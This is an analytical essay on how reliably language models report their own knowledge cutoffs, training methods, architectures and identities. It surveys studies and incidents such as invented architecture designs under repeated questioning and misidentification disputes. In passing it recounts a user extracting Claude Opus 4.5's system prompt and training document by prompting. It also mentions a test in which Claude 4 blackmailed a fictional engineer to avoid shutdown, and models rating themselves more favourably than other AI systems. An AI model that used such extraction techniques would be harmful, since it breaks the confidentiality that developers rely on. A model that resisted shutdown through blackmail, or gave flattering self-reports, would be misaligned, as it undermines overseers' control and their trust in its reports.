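A model that correctly repeats its developer's stated cutoff date can still mislead users about how current its knowledge is. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date of the source version that best matches what a model has learned. For example, a model with a declared cutoff in 2023 could have learned mostly from a 2022 version of the tax code and give out-of-date advice.

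"Dated Data: Tracing Knowledge Cutoffs in Large Language Models" estimates effective cutoffs using monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. It measures each model's perplexity on every version, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. The month with the lowest average perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

For models trained on the Pile, a public dataset with a Wikipedia copy from March 2020, the method gave March 2020. For RedPajama 7B it gave mid-2019, even though the training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023. Cheng and colleagues searched the RedPajama data and found that more than 80% of its Wikipedia text dated from before 2023.

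"Dated Data: Tracing Knowledge Cutoffs in Large Language Models" identified two reasons a model's effective cutoff can be earlier than its stated one. A new crawl of the web collects many old pages, including outdated copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. The software developers use to remove duplicates can also miss two versions of a page that differ only in spacing or citation numbers. The Pile avoided the problem partly because its creators included the March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. The effective cutoff was earlier in a version of the Pile without duplicates.

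Van Adrichem and colleagues found that estimates from the perplexity method differ from the declared training cutoff by 2.71 years on average, compared with 10 months for their own verb test. The method is therefore a poor way to recover that date, but its estimates aren't necessarily wrong, because they measure something other than the declared cutoff.

Declared cutoff dates can also be too early. Paleka and colleagues point out that developers publish them to warn users when answers become unreliable, and do not guarantee that the model knows nothing about later events. The date may cover only pretraining, while post-training can use more recent examples. Paleka and colleagues treat the model's release date as the only firm limit, and even that fails if the system prompt contains newer facts. One reported system prompt for Claude's chat product mentioned the US presidential inauguration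 of January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

In recent measurements, the training data of two models seems to extend past their declared cutoff dates. In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested models on 200 multiple-choice questions about finance for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. They fitted the monthly scores with a line that starts level, slopes down and levels off again. The measured date is the first month at the lower level, and the range in the last column contains 90% of the dates they got by repeating the analysis on resampled questions.

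| Model | Declared | Measured | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 Apr 2026 | Jun 2026 | Jun 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 Feb 2026 | Jun 2026 | Mar to Jun 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Mar 2026 | Mar 2026 | Mar to Jun 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Jun 2026 | Jun 2026 | Mar to Jul 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Feb 2025 | Feb 2025 | Jul 2024 to Apr 2025 |

If GPT-6 Astra knew nothing from after 30 April, its scores should have reached the lower level in May. The extra month could come from newer text in post-training. GPT-5.6 Sol's gap is larger but less certain, because its range begins in March, the first full month after its declared cutoff.

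A measured cutoff date also depends on the questions asked. LLMLagBench puts the last drop for Llama 3.3 70B in September 2023, while the financial test by Qian and colleagues puts the end of its knowledge in mid-2021. The model may well have learned the main news stories of 2022 without memorising that year's monthly exchange rates.

Researchers don't always agree on the cutoff date a developer has declared. The LLMLagBench table gives July 2024 for gpt-oss-120b, but *Re-Search* (2026), a study of how models come up with research ideas, gives June 2024. *Re-Search* also gives August 2025 for GPT-5.4, while *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, gives June 2025. If GPT-5.4 gave its own cutoff as June 2025, the answer would be correct according to *ORQA* but two months early according to *Re-Search*.

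A model sometimes has two correct cutoff dates. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic gives February 2025 as the cutoff for reliable knowledge and July 2025 as the end of the training data. Li and colleagues compared their measured date with the February cutoff, and the two matched. If they had used July, the same result would have looked five months early. A fair test would accept either date, just as it would accept either the total or the active parameter count.

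## Training methods and the stock account of human feedback

When a user asks "How were you trained?", a model often says that its developer trained it on a very large collection of text, fine-tuned it on examples, and then used RLHF to make its answers more helpful. Nobody seems to have counted how often models give this stock answer or how often it is right. Researchers can check a stated cutoff date by testing what a model knows about the news, but no similar test reveals which post-training method a developer used, so they have to compare the answer with a published recipe.

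### General knowledge counted as self-knowledge

In *Self-Cognition in Large Language Models* (2024), Chen, Shi and colleagues collected answers of this kind from 48 models. They opened each conversation with a prompt suggesting that the "assistant" was only a persona with a deeper identity underneath, then asked four questions. The second was whether the model had "detailed knowledge of the entire development process of large language models". Thirty-eight models passed, and Chen and colleagues counted them as aware of their own architecture.

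The question is about language models in general, so anyone who has read an introduction to the subject could answer it without knowing how a particular developer trained a particular model. The two answers printed in the study as examples of a pass show this problem, and neither mentions RLHF.

One answer includes the sentence "I have been trained on a massive dataset of text from the internet" and lists six steps from data collection to deployment. One step is "stopword removal", which means deleting very common words such as "the" and "of". Older software for sorting documents often did this, but a model trained on text without those words couldn't write an ordinary sentence. The answer then gives BERT, RoBERTa and Transformer-XL, models from 2018 and 2019, as products of the process.

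In the other answer, which still counted as a pass, the model mentions transformers and fine-tuning but declines to describe its own development because "that information is proprietary".

The opening prompt could also suggest answers to the models. It listed guesses about the deeper identity, including that it might learn from its interactions with people. GPT-4o replied, "My underlying architecture is designed to learn from interactions". A conversation doesn't change a released model's parameters, though OpenAI can use it to train later models. A user who believed GPT-4o might wrongly expect that correcting it would improve its answers to everyone else. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have been playing a role.

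### How RLHF works

RLHF usually follows supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, which uses much less data than pretraining. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, gives an example with about 0.6 billion tokens for fine-tuning and 4 trillion for pretraining.

In RLHF itself, people first see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. The scores should fit the formula

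chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(*b* − *a*)),

where *a* and *b* are the scores of the two answers. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time.

The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training changes the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score if the model drifts too far from its starting version, since it could otherwise learn strange answers that happen to score well. In this last step, the model therefore learns from predicted human feedback, and nobody needs to read most of the answers it learns from.

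The people who compare answers are also unlikely to correct a wrong account of training, because they rarely know how the developer trained the model. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that they often choose a confident answer with a small error over a hedged, accurate one. If so, they would tend to prefer a fluent account of three training stages to "I don't have details of my own training". The argument concerns answers in general, and developers can tell their raters to reward honesty about what a model doesn't know.

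Šekrst traced statements about consciousness, another kind of self-description, through the published training stages of OLMo 2. The standard denial of consciousness was almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the example conversations used for fine-tuning. Preference training then made the remaining claims of consciousness rarer. When Šekrst removed the chat template, the text that marks whose turn it is, most of the trained self-description disappeared. The models in the study had at most 1.4 billion parameters, and much larger models may behave differently.

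Šekrst concludes that a trained denial of consciousness is no better as evidence than a trained claim of it. A developer can, however, check a trained answer about training methods. Nobody at Ai2 could look up whether OLMo 2 is conscious, but somebody there knew how the institute trained it and could have written a complete answer. The fine-tuning answer that Ai2 wrote left out most of the recipe.

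### Recipes that the stock answer doesn't fit

Tülu 3 is from 2024, but it is still a good test case because Ai2 published its data, its code and a description of each stage. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) explain in *Tülu 3* that early assistants followed the pattern of OpenAI's InstructGPT, which was fine-tuning followed by training on preferences. Developers have since added further rounds of training, text written by models, and other training methods. Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, so Ai2 did not do the pretraining. Ai2 then used supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in that order.

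Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, also uses pairs of better and worse answers, but it doesn't need a separate reward model. Instead, it treats the change in an answer's probability as the answer's score:

score = *β* × ln(new probability / old probability).

The developer chooses the number *β* to control how far the model can drift. Training adjusts the model so that these scores fit the recorded choices under the same formula as before. Suppose *β* is 1, and training has doubled the probability of the better answer and halved that of the worse one. The scores differ by ln 2 − ln ½ = ln 4, so the formula gives the better answer a 1 / (1 + ¼) = 80% chance of being chosen.

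If Tülu 3 gave the stock answer that it was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it would be right that it learned from preferences but wrong about the method. It learned from them through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on a fixed set of pairs without the loop of writing and scoring answers that makes RLHF reinforcement learning. The feedback was also mostly not human, because GPT-4o rated most of the answers that Ai2 used to make the pairs.

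The last stage of Tülu 3's training is reinforcement learning, but the rewards come from a program that checks the model's answers, not from human feedback. This works for maths problems and for instructions such as writing a set number of paragraphs, but not for judging whether a poem is good. People may have written the problems and solutions, but they don't compare the model's answers.

Anthropic also trains Claude with a constitution, a written description of how the model should behave. It has used such a document since 2023. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the document to generate training data, including example conversations, responses that fit its values and rankings of possible responses. These rankings can serve the same purpose as human comparisons, so "human feedback" describes this part of the process poorly, although people wrote most of the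 principles the model applied.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts of this training: documents based on the constitution, high-quality example responses to difficult questions, and a varied set of reinforcement learning tasks. The documents include fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. The stock answer doesn't cover the documents, because they look like ordinary pretraining text and contain no user or assistant.

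At the time of Claude 4, by contrast, the training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless was mostly ordinary RLHF on chat conversations. Anthropic changed this after finding that Claude 4 could behave badly as an agent with tools. In one test scenario, it blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down.

| Model | Published steps after pretraining | "RLHF" in the stock answer |
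|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | Fine-tuning, DPO, checked rewards | Wrong |
| OLMo 2 | Fine-tuning, DPO, checked rewards | Wrong |
| Claude 4 | Mostly RLHF on chats, for behaviour | Right but incomplete |
| Newer Claude models | Constitution documents, example responses, varied reinforcement learning | Leaves out the most distinctive part |

The stock answer is still partly true of newer Claude models, since Kutasov and colleagues mention a preference model that Anthropic uses for RLHF. But a user who asked both Claude 4 and a newer model could get identical answers and miss a large change in how Anthropic trains its models.

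Kutasov and colleagues also ran an experiment that could help developers improve answers to this question. They rewrote a set of documents about Claude's values as chats, in which a user asks a question and the reply gives the same information. They then trained separate models on the two versions. The models trained on documents recalled the facts better and made up fewer. This may be because a model learns facts mainly from documents in pretraining, while chats mainly teach it how an assistant talks. A chat about an unfamiliar subject might even teach the model that the assistant makes things up when asked about that subject.

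The experiment did not cover training methods or parameter counts. But if the result applies to them too, Ai2 might have done better to give OLMo 2 several documents about how it was trained than to repeat 24 example conversations.

### Swapping the answer

An answer about training is generic if another company's model could give it with only the names changed. Such an answer contains no information about the model that gives it. For example, "My developers trained me on a large amount of text and refined me with human feedback" could come from Claude 4, GPT-4o or many others. By contrast, "Ai2 built me on Llama 3.1 and trained me with DPO and then with automatically checked rewards" is true of Tülu 3 and would be false of Claude.

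A specific answer can still be a confabulation. If a model said that 4,217 people had compared its answers, the number would be wrong for almost any other model, but it could be wrong for this one too. Testing whether an answer would also fit other models therefore shows only whether it is informative. The reader still needs a published description of the model's training to find out whether the answer is true.

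Blandfort and Pawar made this kind of swap with numbers, using models' predictions of their own behaviour in nine evaluations on topics such as demographic bias, lying under pressure, cheating on tasks and giving in to a user who pushes back. They divided each evaluation into conditions and measured a rate for each condition. In the test of giving in, the conditions were academic subjects and the rate was how often the model abandoned a correct answer. A good prediction had to identify the subjects where this happened most.

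Llama 3.3 70B predicted a rate of 0% for every subject, so its answers couldn't rank the subjects. When it was given the exact questions, its predictions correlated with its real rates at 0.20. The other models' average behaviour correlated with those rates at 0.37.

Across all nine evaluations, a model's answers about itself predicted its behaviour no better than its answers about AI agents in general, or than other models' answers about themselves. Blandfort and Pawar also found that a model's answers about itself correlated almost as strongly with other models' behaviour (0.25 on average) as with its own (0.27).

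This could simply mean that the models all behave alike, in which case a generic answer would be a good one. To check, Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of a model's behaviour was its own with the formula

1 − (*r*/*c*)²,

where *r* is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average, and *c* is the highest correlation that the noise in the measurements allows. If *r* were 0.6 and *c* were 0.9, for example, about 56% of the reliable variation would be specific to the model. The estimates ran from about 4% in a test of ability, where the models found the same subjects hard, to about 97% in tests of whether agents follow company policies. In some of the evaluations, then, there was plenty for a model to know about itself.

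The models also made little use of records of their own behaviour. When the prompt included a model's measured rates from other conditions, the model's predictions reached a correlation of 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28 when given the same records about that model. The study did not find that larger or newer models described themselves more accurately.

The one clear effect of asking about "you" was to make the answers more flattering. When a high rate was harmful, models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

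The study's nine evaluations tested what models know about their behaviour. None asked about their training, such as whether a developer had used RLHF or DPO. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn a shared picture of AI assistants from text about them. This would also explain the stock answer, but nobody has tested that extension of their result.

### Evidence that models can know themselves

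Some experiments have found self-knowledge that another model can't easily match. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about answers they had not yet given. For example, a model had to give the second character of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the correct answer was "u". The models had to answer immediately, without writing the word first.

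At first the models did poorly. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained other models on the same kind of examples of that model's behaviour. If the training examples were the only source of knowledge, a different model of similar ability should have learned just as much from them.

| Model whose behaviour was the target | Predicts itself | Another model predicts it |
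|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

More training did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama's behaviour levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o then predicted its new behaviour correctly 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although it had not been trained on any examples of predicting the new behaviour.

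They suggest that the network works out part of the answer it would give and uses that part to predict a feature of the answer. That would explain why the method failed for longer responses. The models could not predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, or even how long a response would be. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would give in to a user. Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time.

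This makes the two studies easier to reconcile. The network can compute the next word while it answers the question, but that computation doesn't store a rate across hundreds of conversations. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on their own records, the models got better at the predictions they were trained on, but the gains did not transfer broadly. The training also changed the models' behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it.

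A training method is even harder for a model to detect in itself than a rate. DPO was derived from the same goal as RLHF, a high reward with little drift from the starting model. In theory, if both methods start from the same model and use the same preferences, they produce the same final model, so nothing inside it could reveal which method its developer had used. Real training runs don't match the theory exactly and may leave traces of the method, but nobody seems to have shown that a model can detect these traces in itself.

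Binder and colleagues don't count knowledge of facts of this kind as introspection. One of their examples is "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI", which a model probably gets from fine-tuning data or the prompt. Their training also didn't consistently improve scores on most of a separate set of tests of what a model knows about itself and its situation.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that training can make a model describe its own internal procedures accurately, but recommends checking these descriptions with more rigorous methods when much depends on them. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution*, published by Anthropic, that Claude may be unsure whether its introspective reports match what is happening inside it.

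### The text that Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced

In late 2025, a model did reproduce something true and previously unpublished about its own training. On the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, a user named Richard Weiss tried to get it to reveal its system prompt. Some of the replies included a section labelled "soul_overview", about Claude's character and values. Weiss at first suspected the model had invented it, because earlier Claude models had made up parts of their system prompts.

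Willison's *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (2025) recounts that Weiss then regenerated the reply ten times, and the only difference was one missing remark in brackets. To recover the rest, Weiss ran several copies of the model and combined their output, according to The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude's character*. The result was about 14,000 tokens long. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accidentally Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model's 'Soul'* reported that other users obtained identical passages.

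Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, then confirmed publicly that the text came from a real document. "We did train Claude on it, including in SL [supervised learning]", Askell wrote, adding that the extracted versions were not always completely accurate but that most were "pretty faithful". Staff had nicknamed the document the "soul doc", and Claude had picked up the name. *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) reports that Askell later told Axios that Anthropic dropped the word "soul" partly because of what it might suggest about the model.

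Anthropic published a revised version as Claude's constitution in January 2026. It is much longer, at more than 35,000 tokens (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*), but the openings of both versions contain the same 28 consecutive words about why Anthropic thinks safety-focused companies should build advanced AI. Claude Opus 4.5 produced those words weeks before the constitution was public, so it can't have copied them from there.

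This case differs from an ordinary claim about training because Anthropic had trained the model on the text and confirmed this, and because the wording stayed almost the same across attempts. The stable wording was good evidence even before Askell's statement. A model can repeat "70 billion parameters" ten times because it is a common size, but there is no similarly common 14,000-token document for it to repeat. Results from other users added to the evidence, because a single prompt at a low temperature can produce the same invention every time. Still, only Anthropic could settle whether the text came from a real document and how the company had used it.

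The text describes the character Anthropic wanted Claude to have, so Claude could reproduce it without information about its own training. Askell supplied the fact that Anthropic had used it in supervised learning. The published constitution does include one training detail, a mention of "training on documents like this one". A Claude model that learned this passage could add a true and specific step to the stock answer. But anyone can now copy the constitution freely, so other companies' models may learn the passage too, and one that misidentifies itself as Claude could give the same answer.

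## Detailed architectures produced under repeated questioning

Claude Opus 4.5 gave long, specific and stable replies about its character, which came from a real document. Answers about a model's architecture can look just as reliable without being based on one. In September 2026, a researcher reported on 60 sessions in which six models drew up designs for language models, some with equations, exact dimensions and a parameter budget. None of the sessions produced parameters, source code or anything else that could confirm a company's real design.

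### Sixty sessions with six models

The researcher held ten separate sessions with each model, each time asking what design it would prefer, then for the details, and finally for a complete diagram made of text characters. The requests described an audience that included schoolchildren.

In most of the designs, the system turns the question into a block of numbers and revises the block for several rounds before writing any words, with more rounds for harder problems. It also has a memory, specialist modules for different kinds of work, a part that checks the result and a rule for when to stop.

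In one or two sessions per model, the answer went much further. These are examples from the most detailed designs.

| Model | Figures in the design | How the model presented it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 128 working slots, at most 32 rounds | A proposal; the model could not inspect its own implementation |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Few fixed sizes, such as 64 or 256 slots | Hypothetical |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.6 billion parameters | A proposal; the model could not inspect its own blueprint |
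| Claude Opus 4.8 | Seven recurrent layers for each full attention layer | A wishlist |
| Grok 4.6 | 48 blocks, 64 experts with 4 active | A proposed system with its own name, HMR Net |
| Gemini Pro | Few | A "dream" design, with some later wording that sounds like the current model |

Ten sessions are too few to tell how often a model describes its architecture in this much detail. If it happens in one session out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from under 1% to about 45%.

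### More detail from the same information

None of the requests gave a model any information about its own network. By the third request, the only new material in the input was the user's wishes and the model's own earlier answers. Those answers help explain why the finished designs are internally consistent. If a model has already written that its design has 128 slots, it will probably use 128 in later equations.

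A longer description is also less likely to be entirely right. If a model guesses ten figures independently, and each has a 50% chance of being correct, which is generous, the chance that all ten are correct is 1 in 1,024. Yet most readers would find a description with ten figures more convincing than a vague one.

The arithmetic in Claude Opus 5's parameter budget is correct, but the budget almost certainly isn't that of the model that wrote it. The design has a width of 8,192, and the method used for Llama 3.1 8B gives about 0.69 billion parameters per layer. Four layers therefore have 2.8 billion and six have 4.1 billion, matching the figures in the answer. But Nikolić estimated that Anthropic's main models already had at least 400 billion parameters before Opus 5, nearly 40 times the total in the design.

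GPT-6 Astra's design is smaller still. The dimensions in its answer, which gives no total, add up to roughly 0.4 billion parameters, about a twentieth of Llama 3.1 8B. The answer describes the design as a prototype, so it is not a false statement about Astra, but a reader who took the diagram for a leak of Astra's real architecture would be badly wrong.

The researcher calls it an "epistemic jailbreak" when a model gets less careful about where its details come from as the requests become more specific. A jailbreak usually means getting a model to break its rules, and it is hard to see which rule these models broke. Astra stayed careful deep into the technical part, where it wrote that even if a slot seems to represent a lemma (a step in a proof), no one could say that it does without independent evidence.

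### Parts from published papers

Four published papers contain most of the unusual parts of the design Claude Opus 5 wrote, in several places with the same symbols, so it could have written the design without inside information.

The design uses bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 that computers use to store text, instead of tokens. It groups the bytes into patches of varying length, a method described in *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024). A small model estimates how uncertain the next byte is, written *H*. One rule starts a new patch when *H* rises above a threshold *θ*g, and another starts one when *H* has increased by more than *θ*r since the previous byte. Pagnoni and colleagues compared these rules as alternatives, but Opus 5 joined them with "or", keeping both symbols.

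The rounds of revision closely match Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. Their model has a few opening layers (the prelude), a core that runs again and again, and a few closing layers (the coda). With *r* rounds, its effective depth is

2 + 4*r* + 2,

or 132 layers for 32 rounds. Opus 5 uses the same three names and gives the depth as 4 + 6*r* + 4, or 200 layers for 32 rounds. In both, training sends corrections back through only the last eight rounds.

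To decide when to stop, Opus 5 uses a formula from Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*. The network gives a probability *λ* of stopping at each round, provided it has not stopped already, so the chance of stopping at round *n* is

*λ*ₙ × (1 − *λ*₁) × (1 − *λ*₂) × … × (1 − *λ*ₙ₋₁).

If *λ* is always 0.5, the network has a 50% chance of stopping at the first round, 25% at the second and 12.5% at the third. Opus 5 also copies *PonderNet*'s penalty for stopping patterns that stray from a chosen curve of this shape, which keeps the network from always stopping immediately.

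The memory comes from Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*. It is a small network that keeps learning while the model runs, according to

*M*ₜ = (1 − *α*ₜ)*M*ₜ₋₁ + *S*ₜ.

Here *M* is the memory, *α* is the share of it to forget, and *S* is a correction that is larger when the new input is more surprising. Opus 5's equation is identical.

All four papers were public by February 2025, more than a year before Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026. The researcher accepts that public research could explain the designs, but cites only *Byte Latent Transformer* and *Titans*. The paper by Geiping and colleagues, one of the two left out, is the closest match. The case for this explanation is therefore stronger than the study suggests. Anthropic could use some of these methods in private, but the answer isn't evidence of that, since a model trained on the papers could write the same thing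 without any private information.

### What agreement between answers can show

In all 20 sessions with the two Claude models, the models described a design that reads bytes instead of tokens. This is the most consistent detail about one company's models in the whole study, but it is almost certainly false of the models themselves, since Anthropic publishes Claude's limits in tokens and runs a service that counts them. The question was about a preferred design, so the answers aren't lies or mistakes. But a reader who treated repetition as a sign of truth would have believed that Claude itself reads bytes.

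Repetition is evidence for a leak only if a leak would produce it more often than a habit would:

new odds of a leak = old odds × (chance of agreement if leak / chance of agreement if habit).

Suppose a model with real knowledge would always give the same outline in all ten sessions, and a model with only a strong habit would have a 90% chance of doing the same. Ten matching outlines would then multiply the odds of a leak by 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1, raising a 1% probability to about 1.1%. A habit could not explain the long text that Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced, but in the September sessions only the outline was stable. The exact figures, which would matter most in a leak, appeared too rarely to check whether they repeat.

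Agreement between models from different companies is weaker evidence that an answer is true than it seems, because the models learn from much of the same text. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that different models often give strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions, sometimes with long identical passages. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute much of that paper's analysis, but they also found plenty of agreement. When they asked 15 models from three companies for metaphors about time, 604 of the 750 answers compared time to a river.

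Models can even agree about things that don't exist. In *Shared Imagination* (2024), one model wrote multiple-choice questions about an invented concept, and other models often chose the answer it had marked as correct. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often make the same mistakes on real questions, and that more accurate models do so more. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions both got wrong, although the companies had announced no link between the two models.

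The overlap between GPT-5.6 Sol's design and GPT-6 Astra's is one of the less surprising matches, because both models come from OpenAI, which could easily have reused training data. The researcher nevertheless found it particularly striking.

The imagined audience of children also affected the answers. In further sessions without it, the designs varied much more and the common outline no longer appeared reliably. Since a model's real number of layers doesn't depend on its audience, the difference might reflect the kind of answer that suits children.

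### From proposal to claim

Claude Opus 5 produced the diagram after first expressing doubt that it could inspect itself. A screenshot of the diagram leaves out that doubt and shows only a technical drawing with exact numbers. If the person sharing it adds "from Claude Opus 5", readers can't tell whether Opus 5 is the author or the subject.

The study has this problem too. The caption under its drawing of Opus 5's design names the model and describes what "the architecture" does, but the warning that the design is a proposal appears only in the text above the drawings. The caption for GPT-6 Astra includes the warning, which is safer. The researcher recommends that models keep such labels inside their diagrams, tables and equations.

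Some people publish their conversations with a model as possible leaks. SpecterOps' *Emergent Architectural Leakage in Frontier Models* (2026), for example, presents a chat with Claude as a "possible disclosure of its internal architecture".

Gemini Pro sometimes blurred the line between proposing a design and describing itself, without being led to do so. It introduced its system as a dream, but some of its later wording reads like an explanation of how Gemini already works. These passages come closest to confabulation. That word is too strong for most of the other designs, because a proposal such as "I would use 128 slots" needs no information to support it, unlike the claim "I have 128 slots". The researcher's term "blueprint mirage", meaning a stable design that looks better sourced than it is, fits those designs better.

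### Weak points in the study

The evidence for a shared outline depends on the researcher's reading of the answers. A summary table rates the six models' main designs on 13 features. Of the 78 ratings, 50 are "yes", 25 are "partial", three are "some" or "few", and none is "no". Astra gets "partial" for specialist modules, although according to its answer the prototype needs no mixture of experts. With ratings this generous, almost any ambitious design would fit the outline.

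The study also lacks a good comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues make this objection to *Artificial Hivemind*, which counted two answers as converging if their similarity score was above 0.8. They showed that 20% to 32% of pairs expressing different ideas also scored above 0.8 because both answers responded to the same prompt. Likewise, anyone asked to describe an ideal AI system will probably mention memory and checking. The researcher could have given the same requests to human engineers, or asked the models to design a system for an imaginary company.

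The sessions without the schoolchildren are the closest thing to a control group, but the study's list of limitations gives only the size of the main sample, which is 60, and not the number of these sessions. Two or three varied answers would be much weaker evidence than 60. The requests also mentioned a mathematics olympiad, and the researcher acknowledges that only randomised sessions could separate its effect from that of the children or the request for a diagram.

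### A test with known answers

A stricter test would question models whose designs are public. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists the layers, widths and other dimensions of 39 open-weight models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and OLMo. A tester could ask each model about its present design in some sessions and the design it would prefer in others, with the audience chosen at random and web search turned off. After every request, the tester would count the figures, check them against the model's configuration file and note whether any caveat remained. If repeated questioning adds detail but no information, the number of figures should rise from one request to the next without a rise in the share that are correct.

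Such a test needs questions that catch a model that always has an answer. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) altered the internal computation of eight open-weight models and asked them whether anything had changed, but also asked in sham runs where nothing had. A model that always answers yes therefore gets no credit. Over 11,216 pairs of runs, the models' reports separated real changes from shams with a score of 0.5007, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A simple statistical tool that read the activity inside two of the models detected the changes in 75% and 96% of cases, so the information was present in those models but didn't reach their answers. The largest model tested had 15 billion parameters, so bigger ones may do better.

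As a sham question about architecture, a researcher could ask Llama 3.1 8B how many experts it has in each layer. It has none, so any number above zero would be invented.

Correct answers also need checking. Llama 3.1 8B could guess its 32 layers and width of 4,096, since those values are common for models of its size. Kimi K3's 93 layers would be much harder to guess. The tester could ask other models about Llama's design to see whether Llama describes it more accurately than they do. The tester could also search OLMo 2's training data for the source of a correct answer.

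## How people use these answers and what follows

People who ask a model about itself often have something to decide, such as whether a company copied a rival's model, whether a service is running the model they paid for, or whether a chatbot is out of date. Few run controlled tests before relying on the answer, so a wrong one can lead to an accusation against a company or appear as a figure in a research paper.

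### Judging where a model came from

In 2023, users of Spark, a model from the Chinese speech technology company iFlytek, found that it seemed to accept OpenAI as its developer. When one of them asked for details of its API, Spark gave a link to OpenAI's site. Some people suspected Spark was ChatGPT under another name. iFlytek denied this and said it had trained Spark on widely used data, which included links to OpenAI's developer pages.

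Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, took this dispute as the starting point for a study of 27 models. They prepared 77 questions about identity, such as "Who are you?", and stopped questioning a model once it made a mistake. Seven models (26%) misidentified themselves, most often by naming the wrong creator. Spark made no mistakes because by then it answered every such question with the same sentence about its name and developer. This answer doesn't settle the dispute, since a company that had renamed ChatGPT could have added the same sentence.

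Li and colleagues tested whether the models that gave the wrong name were copies of the models they named. They gave models the same ordinary questions and compared how often each one used nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. Two sizes of GPT-2 produced very similar patterns. The six wrongly named models that could be tested differed clearly from the models they named, so the researchers concluded that the wrong names were hallucinations. They could not test the seventh because it had no API.

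The comparison is good evidence that a model isn't just ChatGPT under another name, but it can't rule out that the developer trained the model on ChatGPT's answers. A model trained that way could pick up the name "ChatGPT" and still write differently.

A larger test from 2026, *Some models don’t identify with their official name*, sent each of 102 models 56 requests without a system prompt. Thirty-eight models gave another model's name at least once. Kimi K2.5 did so in 39% of its replies and introduced itself as Claude when a user wrote only "hi". Qwen3 Coder Flash said it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had been released in April 2024, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June.

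The two studies don't show that the problem has grown from 26% of models to 37%. Both count a model as confused after one mistake, so the result depends on how many times the researchers ask. A model that gives a wrong name in 2% of replies has a

1 − 0.98⁵⁶ ≈ 68%

chance of doing so at least once in 56 attempts.

There is separate evidence of copying for Kimi. In February 2026, Anthropic accused Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fake accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In early 2025, OpenAI had suggested that DeepSeek might have trained on answers from OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek V3 sometimes calls itself ChatGPT. These are allegations by competitors, but account records would be much stronger evidence than the name a model gives.

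Anthropic faced the same kind of accusation a few months later. *Did Claude Opus 4.8 distill Alibaba's Qwen?* (Gjorgjievski, 2026) reports that the newly released Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes answered "Qwen" when people asked it in Chinese what model it was. A commentator claimed that Anthropic had trained it on Qwen's output. Other users got "DeepSeek" or the correct name, and one got the correct name by switching to English.

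Gjorgjievski argues that copying would probably have produced the same wrong name every time, and that Chinese web pages full of Qwen's self-introductions are a likelier cause. The web pages are a reasonable explanation, but inconsistent answers are weak evidence against copying. If Anthropic is right about Moonshot AI, Kimi K2.5 was trained on Claude's answers and still gave a wrong name in well under half of its replies.

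A reader of the 2026 test made a better argument against inferring that a model was copied from another because it gives that model's name. Some models trained on text from before 2022, with no name in their example conversations, claim to be Siri or Alexa, and nobody would conclude that their developers had copied Apple's or Amazon's assistant.

### How a wrong name affects trust

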